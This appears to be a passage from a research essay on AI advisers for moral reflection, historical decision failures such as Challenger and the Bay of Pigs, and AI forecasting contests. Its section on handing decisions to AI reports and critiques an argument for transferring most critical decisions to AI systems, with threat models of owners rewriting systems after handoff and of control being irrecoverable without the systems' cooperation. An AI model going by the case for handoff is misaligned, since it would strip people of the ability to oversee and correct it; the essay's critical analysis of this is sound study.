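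The easygoing views subtract the bad from the good and then cap the result at a fairly low level. Oddly, this implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happy galaxies, would be worth nothing, but that adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great.

Fussy views have odd consequences too. Those on which value grows with resources imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Counting the theories on each side doesn't settle how much confidence each deserves, and the methods Forethought considers for averaging across theories lead to conflicting conclusions about which risks to take.

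If an easygoing view is right, the case for reflection is weaker. Surviving societies would more often end up close to the best feasible future anyway, so the two-factor model would give much less reason to favour flourishing over survival. Reflection would still matter, because a society that let people torture digital minds would not be a common-sense utopia. But it would only have to prevent gross errors, rather than find one of a few excellent answers.

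### What AI could add to moral reflection

People often accept a principle before picturing what it permits. Someone might believe that a worker who loves the job is not being wronged. An AI adviser could describe a company that designs minds to love serving, makes a billion copies and deletes each one when its task is finished. A user who finds this horrifying has to revise the principle or explain the horror away. Someone else might believe that every thinking being should have an equal vote. But a million digital voters, doubling in number every six months, would outnumber eight billion people in six and a half years.

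Vivid examples can also mislead. A sad story about a deleted AI would move people whether or not the AI had ever felt anything, and the adviser chooses which story to tell. One safeguard is to hear the strongest case for the other side. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype in which a language model presents one user with a view opposed to their own. Its rationale comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be right or partly right, and that even a wrong one can force people to understand why they believe what they do.

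CONSIDER aims to clarify the user's values, and its designers don't count a change of mind as success. They point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of opinions about immigration may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to a machine that sounds confident. Their paper explains the design and its risks, but trials are needed to find out whether the tool clarifies anyone's values.

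AI could also find out how much of a moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for instance, only because they expect it to have different effects on society. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 1% chance that digital minds feel anything, and Ben thinks there is a 50% chance. An AI adviser could ask each what they would support if the other were right. If Ana would then protect digital minds, she and Ben disagree about facts. They may already agree on a policy, since with a trillion digital minds, even a 1% chance means an expected ten billion feeling beings. If Ana would still say that only humans count, the disagreement is moral, and more research on consciousness won't end it.

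A third use is to predict which ways of deliberating will go wrong. Forethought suggests simulating different decision procedures before setting up new institutions. Some failures are already familiar. Majorities ban things they barely care about but minorities value highly, and voters use their votes to show loyalty to a group. A decision on digital minds might also depend on its timing, because companies that have come to rely on owning them would resist any change. A simulation could run the same assembly hundreds of times while varying who speaks first, who supplies the facts and whether anyone represents the digital minds. If trivial changes reverse the result, the procedure is bad. A stable result could still be wrong, since an assembly of slave owners might have reached the same conclusion every time.

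The company that trains the adviser may also have a stake in the answer. MacAskill expects AI companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. An adviser trained this way might describe digital minds as mere tools, and its users could not easily notice the bias.

### How far argument ended slavery

The history of British abolition weighs against the hope that better arguments lead to better conduct. By 1792, British campaigners against the slave trade had collected hundreds of petitions. Most of the people who signed had never been slaves and had little to gain, so moral argument must have moved many of them. Yet Parliament took until 1807 to ban the trade and until 1833 to pass a law ending slavery in most of the empire.

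Much happened in those years besides argument. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue overthrew their masters and founded Haiti. A huge revolt that began in Jamaica in December 1831 made slavery look dangerous to maintain, and electoral reform in 1832 weakened the planters' allies in Parliament. The 1833 act also gave slave owners £20 million in compensation. The people they had enslaved got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for several more years.

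In the United States, decades of argument failed to persuade most of those who profited from slavery. Southerners were right that abolition would damage their economy, as Williams notes, but they were wrong to think this could outweigh the evil of slavery. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and prevented later amendments from changing this. Too few states ratified it, and slavery ended after a civil war. Forethought mentions that many other countries abolished slavery under British pressure.

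Argument seems to have given people without a stake in slavery a reason to act against it, but revolts, compensation, elections and armies also did much to end slavery. One complicated case can't show how much each contributed, but it suggests that a tool which only improves arguments would do less for digital minds than arguments did for slaves. Wronged groups have usually had to fight for themselves, through protests, strikes and movements. Chickens can't do this, though people slaughter about 200 million of them a day, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

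The £20 million is an example of another way to change a practice, which is to pay the people who benefit from the wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a gentler version called "moral trade", in which people with different values exchange concessions so that each side thinks the world has improved. If treating digital minds well is inexpensive and most people are indifferent to them, a committed minority could buy better treatment. The danger is extortion, because someone who learned how much the minority cared could threaten to mistreat digital minds unless the minority paid.

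### People decide, with AI advice

Proposals for putting moral reflection into practice differ over who should have the final say. The most familiar ones keep people in charge and improve the advice they get, as the personal advisers in Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* are meant to do.

However, people may learn what is right and not care. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish wanting some particular good thing, such as saving forests, from wanting to do whatever turns out to be best. An environmentalist with only the first motive won't switch causes after learning that another matters more. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would reject the conclusions of a wiser version of themselves, much as a lecture on online privacy would have confused a Sumerian priest.

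If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people avoid hearing about them, or hear about them and do nothing, as many do with appeals to give more to charity. Greater wealth may not make people much more likely to do good, either. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that potential income.

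Advice should therefore work best against mistakes people already want to avoid. A government that wants to protect any mind that can suffer will welcome evidence about which minds can, but one that profits from owning digital minds may choose advisers who tell it not to worry, as politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook. Moral trade partly addresses the objection, since a minority that does care can bargain with everyone else. After considering such possibilities, MacAskill raised his estimate of flourishing from under 1% of the best feasible future to nearly 10%, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after further analysis.

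### A long reflection

Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe, then take its time to work out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. He calls this the Long Reflection. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on the blog of the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, defends a version of it. The essay argues that if people had settled other planets a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and if they went today, they might take factory farming. The wait need not be long, because AI might do more thinking in a few years than people could do in a thousand.

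A reader of the essay objected that humanity could die out while it was reflecting. How much this matters depends on how good the future would be without the wait. Suppose waiting carries a 10% risk of extinction. If expected flourishing is 10%, the wait must raise it to just over 11% to break even. If expected flourishing is already 80%, the wait must raise it to about 89%. People with easygoing moral views therefore have much less reason to accept the delay.

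The same reader warned that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against experience, and preferred to reflect while expanding. An argument with twenty steps, each 95% reliable, has a 36% chance of containing no error. Trying things out would reveal some mistakes, such as a form of government that makes people miserable, but it wouldn't reveal that contented digital servants had been wronged.

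Reflection may also fail to bring people's moral views together. People agree about a lot today, but they have done very little moral reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from one spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. If there are no moral truths for them to converge on, even two people who both want to maximise happiness could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind should have them.

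A long reflection could still end in a good compromise. One group might turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while a group that cares about total happiness takes the other galaxies. Compromise works less well when both groups want all the resources for incompatible purposes.

Governments could adopt the idea piecemeal, by making big decisions temporary. MacAskill told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in February 2026 that locking in today's best guesses could preserve errors nobody can see yet. Forethought recommends laws and institutions that lapse unless legislators renew them, especially on AI rights and space resources. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

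Temporary laws would work better for some questions about digital minds than for others. A ban on selling digital minds could expire and be debated again, but a law giving them the vote would be much harder to undo, because they might soon be the majority that decides whether to renew it.

### Handing decisions to AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) bases an argument for handoff on people's indifference to moral advice. If people would ignore an AI that told them to take wild animals or digital minds seriously, better advice won't prevent the worst errors. The paper compares letting people overrule AI systems to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, because these systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

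The essay, which Bentham's Bulldog wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** they want to find moral truths and are good at looking for them, perhaps better than the best human philosophers.
- **No lock-in:** they remain willing to revise their values.
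- **Coherence:** their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** they are far more capable than people.
- **Testing:** they have done well on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then spent a period advising people on high-stakes decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future run on a sensible compromise between moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of an ideal one, and that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of the compromise's value, or under 1% of what is possible. These guesses assume a fussy view, and there would be far less to gain from handing over control on an easygoing one.

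Handoff to AI would take power away from nearly everyone alive. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds will probably be digital, so keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise many more minds than handoff would. Humans could keep the solar system while AI systems managed the rest of the universe. Voters already hand decisions to elected representatives, and few people object that children can't vote.

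The comparison with representatives is weak because voters can remove them. The appeal to numbers also assumes that digital minds matter morally, but whether they do is one of the questions that reflection is supposed to answer. If they feel nothing, people will have given up self-government for nobody's benefit. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves also won't accept that enough good decisions can make up for losing that right.

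A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a more practical danger. States and companies can rewrite the AI systems they control, so whoever holds that power could take over every institution that depends on those systems. Bentham's Bulldog answered that systems controlled this way wouldn't be virtuous. The reader replied that their owners could make them truly virtuous, wait for the handoff and then change them. None of the six conditions directly rules this out. The essay suggests an international project, or requiring AI systems from several companies to agree before they act, but the reader thought a handful of conspirators could get around that requirement.

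There may also be no moral truths for the AI to find. In that case, Bentham's Bulldog would have it act like a parliament in which each moral view gets seats in proportion to how many people would hold it after ideal reflection. Anthropic similarly hopes, in its written principles for its model Claude, that Claude will follow a "true, universal ethics" if there is one, and otherwise a consensus that could grow out of humanity's moral traditions. One commenter doubted that anyone has enough information about people's values to work out such a compromise.

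Checking the AI's answers would be hard in either case. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, and then asking the systems whether moral truths exist. Philosophers could judge how well an AI argues, but they disagree about the answers. Another commenter asked why an AI aligned with human values would ever endorse a morality that humans reject. If it never would, handoff can't correct humanity's deepest mistakes. Otherwise, people need a way to tell moral insight from a failure of alignment before they give up the power to intervene.

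Bentham's Bulldog doubts that human control is the more cautious choice, since people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Bentham's Bulldog would make an early handoff to AI reversible through a legal process for taking back control. But people who keep power can still hand it over later, and once they have given it to far more capable systems, they can take it back only if those systems cooperate.

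## Historical cases: decisions that better reasoning might have changed

AI advice can prevent catastrophes only if careful reasoning affects how big decisions turn out. Social scientists have tested whether it does on real crises for decades. Many start from the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, in which members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop criticising their own plan.

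### Whether careful procedure leads to better outcomes

In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined how American presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War. They checked each decision for seven faults: considering too few options, not thinking through the objectives, overlooking the risks of the favoured option, searching poorly for information, reading it selectively, not reconsidering rejected options, and not planning for setbacks. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Crises handled with more of these faults tended to end worse on both measures.

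Janis was testing his own theory, and the study covered only 19 cases. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and one that just passed would be compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about 0.75. The study is therefore better evidence that a link exists than of how strong it is.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises. He argued that new evidence showed the study's sources to be incomplete, and he questioned its conclusions and criteria. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The scores for the other 18 crises are based on less documentation, whoever was right about this one.

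In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) used 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 to test whether hard crises might cause both sloppy decisions and bad results. They coded each decision from case studies, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. The group's structure and its handling of information were both significantly related to the outcomes, while stress and shortage of time had very little effect on them.

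Their 2010 book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, covers 39 decisions and 37 variables. According to a review by Fulton (2010), a former diplomat, only one of the 11 situational variables was significant, while group structure and process again mattered. But there are almost as many variables as decisions, and even if no variable had any effect, separate tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two significant results. The broad finding that group structure and process matter is therefore safer than any claim about a single trait, such as Fulton's reading that leaders who distrust others decide worse.

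Hindsight affects all of these studies. Different people coded the decisions and rated the outcomes, but anyone coding the Bay of Pigs invasion would know that it failed. The historians they relied on also knew, and had looked for ignored warnings. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a study by Philip Tetlock that partly avoids the problem by analysing leaders' own public statements, which hindsight can't change. In the cases Janis blamed on groupthink, leaders spoke more simplistically about the issues and praised their own side more, though they were no harsher about their opponents. Hindsight could still have affected the selection of cases, because Janis knew how they ended when he chose them.

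The political scientist Tyler Jost studied a much larger sample, covering 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. As Mastro (2025) explains in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost found that leaders achieved their goals in crises more often when their military, diplomatic and intelligence officials deliberated together and checked one another's advice. Many leaders avoid this arrangement because well-informed officials can embarrass or even depose them. Mastro objects that officials may also lack good information, and that leaders can misread accurate reports.

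The link may not hold outside foreign policy. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied 30 teams in organisations facing an impending crisis. One group of groupthink symptoms was associated with better performance, and the symptoms of defective decision-making did not significantly predict performance. Perhaps a confident, united team carries out even a mediocre plan well.

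### Kennedy's two decisions on Cuba

In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Eighteen months later, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He consulted many of the same advisers but ran the discussions differently.

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American military chiefs gave an early version of the plan a "fair" chance of success. The general who wrote the assessment later said he had meant about 30%, but Kennedy never saw that number. The planners also said the Cuban exiles could escape to the mountains if the landing failed. This was plausible at the original landing site, but the new one was about 80 miles from those mountains, across swamp. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in the White House, opposed the plan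 in memos but said little in the meetings. The CIA kept the plan from most of its own analysts, who could have judged whether Cubans would rise up in support.

An AI forecaster that reported "30%" would have removed the ambiguity, and an automated briefing could have compared the escape plan with a map. Neither task would have required great intelligence, but someone would have had to give the system access to the secret plan.

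During the missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers debated in secret for most of a week. Separate groups wrote up the cases for an air strike and a naval blockade, then criticised each other's papers. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, and his brother Robert pressed the others to defend their assumptions. Many of the advisers had first favoured an air strike, but Kennedy chose the blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down.

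Laboratory experiments support Kennedy's decision to stay away. In an experiment by Matie Flowers that Esser reviews, groups with directive leaders used less of the available information and proposed fewer solutions. In another, by Carrie Leana, groups tended to go along with directive leaders who stated their preferences early. The evidence is much weaker for the closeness of the group, which Janis suspected was the main cause. A pooled analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between closeness and the quality of decisions.

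Other differences confound the comparison between 1961 and 1962. Kennedy had replaced the head of the CIA and the top military adviser, and the failed invasion had taught him to distrust confident experts. Clark McCauley, whose analysis Esser also covers, divides the missile crisis into two decisions. The group quickly agreed that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley attributes to groupthink, and carefully debated only what form the response should take. If the first decision was a mistake, a tool that only compared the options under discussion would have missed it, but one that prompted the group to explain why it wasn't considering diplomacy might have caught it.

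Kennedy's advisers debated carefully during the Cuban missile crisis, but they lacked facts that the Soviet Union was hiding. American intelligence thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. There were more than 40,000, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that the advisers didn't know were ready for use. An American invasion, which some of Kennedy's military chiefs wanted, could have started a nuclear war.

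### The weapons Iraq did not have

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

Some officials had doubted the evidence. Experts at the Department of Energy thought aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were probably for rockets, while the CIA thought they were for enriching uranium. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one informant, code-named Curveball. German intelligence, which controlled access to him, doubted him, but many readers of the American reports didn't know how much the claim depended on him. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the evidence did not support most of the agencies' main judgements. It also found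 that analysts had built new assessments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward.

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and searched hundreds of sites without finding any weapons stockpiles. Many officials took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them, but a failed search should make anyone less confident that they exist. Suppose an official is 80% sure that the weapons exist, and a round of inspections would have a 60% chance of finding them if they did. If one round finds nothing, the official should be about 62% sure. If a second, equally thorough and independent round also finds nothing, the official should be about 39% sure.

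A claim checker could have traced the reports on the laboratories back to Curveball, so that nobody mistook repetition for confirmation. A forecaster could have updated the odds as the inspectors worked. However, Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had obstructed earlier inspectors, and Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to suspect that he still had some. The agencies' clearest error was overconfidence, since a careful analyst in October 2002 might well have thought that the weapons probably existed.

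It's hard to know whether a less certain estimate would have prevented the war, because some officials had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. In a passage that Fulton quotes, Schafer and Crichlow call the group that chose war "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away". Better intelligence would have had to reach that group in time to change its mind.

### The warnings Stalin rejected

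Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and took much of the Red Army by surprise, although Soviet intelligence had been reporting the preparations for months. Richard Sorge, a spy in Tokyo, warned of an attack, and so did a source inside the German air ministry. When the air ministry source reported in mid-June that the preparations were complete, Stalin wrote an obscene note on the report and called him a "disinformer".

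Stalin expected Hitler to finish the war with Britain before starting another. He also suspected that Britain was spreading rumours to draw him into the war, and German deception encouraged his mistake. Several predicted dates had already passed without an attack, which made new warnings easier to dismiss.

Even someone who doubted the warnings had reason to prepare. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes a framework for choosing how strong a signal should be before it triggers a response, based on the harm from false alarms and missed threats. Suppose putting the army on alert would do 1 unit of harm and being caught unprepared would do 50. If an alert would prevent all of that loss, it's worth ordering whenever the chance of attack is above 2%. Stalin feared that visible preparations would provoke Germany. If this raised the harm from an alert to 10, the threshold would be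 20%, but by June the evidence justified putting the chance of attack higher than that.

An AI forecaster could have made this calculation and allowed for the earlier false alarms. But Stalin already had good reports and was punishing people for sending them. His head of military intelligence until 1940, Ivan Proskurov, had contradicted him, lost the post and was later shot. Proskurov's successor, Filipp Golikov, passed on many warnings in March 1941 but advised Stalin to treat talk of war that spring as disinformation. The people running an AI system would also have feared for their careers and families, and they could have adjusted it until its forecasts matched what Stalin believed.

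### The launch of Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, so hot gas escaped.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the recent history of O-ring problems, or that the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had at first recommended in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation, although its engineers still objected. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

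The engineers were right to worry about the cold, but their argument was weak. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) describes the three-hour teleconference on the night before the Challenger launch. The participants judged the effect of temperature from only part of the data, the seven earlier flights with O-ring damage. Some of those flights had launched in cold weather and some in warm, so there was no obvious pattern.

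Including the flights without damage reveals a link between temperature and damage. Of the 23 earlier flights with usable records, all four launched below 65°F (18°C) had damage, as did only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.4%. Using the full record, Dalal and colleagues estimated at least a 13% risk of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, roughly the temperature at launch. Waiting until it was 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2%.

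An AI adviser with the flight records could have made this comparison in seconds and given the engineers the argument they lacked. A briefing system that searched every contractor's messages could also have told the top officials that engineers still objected.

But managers at NASA and Thiokol had known about the joint for years. According to the Presidential Commission, they first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally accepted it as a risk of flying. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, records that managers there and at Thiokol rejected calls for a delay. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that NASA was cutting back safety programmes as "unrelenting pressure" for more flights grew. Every flight that survived a damaged seal made the risk look more acceptable. Managers who delayed a launch faced visible consequences, and nobody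 would ever see the disaster they had prevented.

### Which failures AI advice could fix

Each disaster involved several kinds of failure. The table sorts them, with the most important one for each decision in bold.

| Decision | Missing information | Poor inference | Unwelcome advice suppressed | Incentives for the bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay of Pigs | How many Cubans would revolt | **Planners trusted an impossible escape route** | Critics kept quiet in meetings | Cancelling would have looked weak |
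| Iraq | No reliable sources inside the weapons programmes | **Analysts explained away failed searches** | Doubts about Curveball did not reach every reader | Some officials wanted Saddam gone anyway |
| German invasion | The exact date of attack | Stalin assumed Hitler would defeat Britain first | **Officials feared contradicting Stalin** | Agreeing with Stalin was safer than being right |
| Challenger | Top officials did not know of the engineers' objections | Participants ignored undamaged flights | **Managers overruled the engineers** | NASA was under pressure to fly more often |

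One could reasonably choose a different main failure, especially for Challenger, where the answer depends on whose decision is considered. The officials who made the final decision lacked information, the people on the teleconference drew a poor inference, and the managers in between had reasons not to pass on bad news.

AI advice should help most when the problem is poor inference. Software can quickly calculate odds, trace claims to a common source and look for omitted data, and the people involved would often welcome the help. AI can also find information that an organisation already has but hasn't shared. Facts that an opponent is hiding are much harder to get. An AI adviser in 1962 could have pointed out that nuclear weapons might be ready for use against an invasion, but it couldn't have confirmed this without new intelligence.

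In every case in the table, someone inside the organisation already had grounds to object. A more accurate adviser wouldn't have helped Stalin much, for example, because he didn't listen to the warnings he had. In the earlier formula for how much risk AI tools could remove, the share of decision-makers who listened would often have been the smallest factor in these cases.

AI might nevertheless make leaders more willing to listen. The leaders Jost describes shut out well-informed officials partly because those officials could turn against them. An AI adviser has no supporters in the army and can't run for office. A leader who would never let generals and diplomats share information with each other might let software compare their reports. But this would also improve dictators' judgement and make it easier for them to do without officials who might refuse an order.

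An AI adviser would also shift influence to whoever sets it up. Columbia SIPA's *The Role of Advisors* (2025) explains that human advisers shape crises by filtering information, framing options and controlling agendas, and that leaders design the process to limit the advisers' influence. Whoever chooses the documents an AI adviser reads would have much the same power, and might be harder to notice.

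Incentive problems are the hardest to fix with advice. In the 1980s the food company Beech-Nut sold adulterated apple juice. Some executives knew the juice was fake, so they didn't need a better forecast. A record of the warnings they had received might have made selling it less attractive, because investigators could read it later. In experiments by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, which Esser reviews, groups that expected to answer for their decisions had more trouble reaching agreement and were less willing to take risks. An AI adviser could record its warnings automatically, but executives who expected that might stop asking it questions.

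### Luck in nuclear near misses

The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of good decision-making partly because it ended well. On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day, American ships were dropping small explosives to force a Soviet submarine to surface. Their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to use it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing. But Kennedy's careful meetings couldn't control what happened inside that submarine, and if the captain had fired, the same meetings would have looked like a failure.

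In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system, though he later said he had not been certain. He was right. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. Petrov's inference was sound, but it was lucky that the officer on duty wasn't someone who would have passed the warning on.

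In 1983, the officer caught an error made by a machine. An AI adviser with access to more sensors might have caught it sooner. If it had relied on the same satellites, it could have repeated the error with more authority, and the officer might have found it harder to overrule.

Survival is weak evidence of how safe these incidents were. Suppose there were five near misses, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a nuclear war. There would still be a 59% chance of avoiding war in all five, and leaders might then conclude that they were good at managing crises. *History, Learning, and International Relations*, from the website E-International Relations, notes that people who succeed are motivated to play down luck and exaggerate their skill. An AI system that learned from histories of the Cold War could pick up the same overconfidence.

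### Disasters that careful reasoning would not have prevented

Ignored warnings are easy to find after a disaster because investigators look for them. Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements in the commission's report on Challenger and found that about twice as many pointed towards groupthink as away from it. But the commission wrote the report to explain an accident. Nobody writes a similar report on a launch that went well, so it's hard to know how often engineers object before a successful flight.

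Suppose an agency makes 1,000 risky decisions. Somebody objects to 900 of them, but the agency always goes ahead. Ten decisions end in disaster, nine of them after an objection. An inquiry would find ignored warnings behind 90% of the disasters, but there were also objections to 90% of the successes. Heeding every objection would prevent nine disasters and cancel 891 successful projects. A useful adviser has to distinguish the nine from the 891. In the Challenger case, the temperature data could have helped to do that, because the coldest flights had a different record.

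Researchers have also mostly chosen examples that ended badly. Esser counts ten well-documented cases of groupthink, and all but one were fiascos or scandals. The exception is the hasty first decision of the missile crisis, which is on the list only because McCauley separated it from the careful second one. Many other groups may have agreed too quickly without bad results.

Groups that reason carefully can also fail. Esser's list of vigilant decisions, those a group considered thoroughly, includes President Ford's 1975 operation to rescue the crew of the Mayaguez, an American ship seized by Cambodian forces. Forty-one American servicemen died in the operation, in which marines attacked an island where the crew was no longer being held. The Cambodians released the crew the same day.

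President Carter's 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran is another case. The plan used eight helicopters and needed at least six. Three dropped out, Carter called off the mission, and eight servicemen died when a helicopter hit a transport plane during the withdrawal. If each helicopter had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing three or more was about 4%. At 20% each, it was about 20%. The failures might also not have been independent, since a dust storm could disable several helicopters at once. A scenario planner might have persuaded Carter to send more helicopters. But it might instead have reported a 4% risk, and a sensible president could have accepted that risk and had the same disaster.

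## Forecasting contests: how well AI predicts events

If a president is told that a rescue mission has a 4% chance of losing too many helicopters, and it then loses them, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the forecast was wrong or the mission was unlucky. Hundreds of forecasts can show how reliable the forecaster is, because about 4% of the events that a good forecaster rates at 4% should happen. Forecasting contests build such records by asking people and AI systems the same questions and waiting for the outcomes.

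### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models with extra software that takes them through a long process of research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040, now that some Silicon Valley philanthropists have started a project to end respiratory infections. In five minutes, and for $8, the system put the chance at 7% and listed 212 sources. One reason it gave was that more than 200 viruses cause colds, and another was that few people would keep using a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three forecasts could still be wrong in the same way, and the outcome won't be known before 2040.

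An AI forecaster needs a question with a definite answer, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026. It searches for recent news and discards pages that are out of date or irrelevant. It also looks for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. For example, if 40 similar companies were rumoured to be about to file and 6 did so within ten weeks, the base rate is 15%. The system then adjusts its forecast up or down from that figure based on the news.

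Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests for bots, makes its own test bots reason in a fixed order. They write down how much time is left, what the answer will be if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be no, and one way it could turn out to be yes, and then give a probability. Metaculus also tells them that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

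Most systems answer each question several times and combine the results. If five runs give 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 60%, the median is 15%, which limits the harm if the 60% run misread an article. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, found that 86% of the winners of one contest combined several forecasts. Winners also called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for everyone else. Some developers also correct the final forecast. If the events a system rates at 80% happen 90% of the time, the software can change every 80% to 90%.

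### Scoring a forecast

That correction makes the system better calibrated, but a useful forecaster needs more than calibration. Someone who knows that it rains on a third of days can say "33%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Here are two invented forecasters on three questions:

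| Question | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Bold forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut interest rates? | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will the prime minister resign? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Will the ceasefire collapse? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.49 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.073** | | **0.168** |

The bold forecaster did better on two of the three questions but lost overall because of one confident mistake. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Answering 33% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated, since one of the three events happened, but it would still have scored 0.22.

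Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a squared error of 0.21 from answering 70%, and 0.25 from answering 90%. But a Brier score means little by itself, because it depends on how hard the questions are. A score of 0.05 would be very bad for predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, but excellent for predicting which startups will succeed. Contests therefore compare forecasters on the same questions.

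### How the bots caught up

Language models showed the first signs of competing with human forecasters in 2024. Halawi and colleagues' *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* described a system that searched the news and came close to the accuracy of human crowds. Schoenegger and colleagues' *LLM Ensemble Prediction Capabilities Rival Human Crowd Accuracy* found that the median forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. The best individual forecasters are harder to match than crowds. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested, and 0.081 for superforecasters.

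Metaculus runs the most direct comparison with top human forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that would resolve by May, and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of them. The bots couldn't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the questions the Pros had not answered, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots were picked. It then pooled each side's forecasts into one team forecast.

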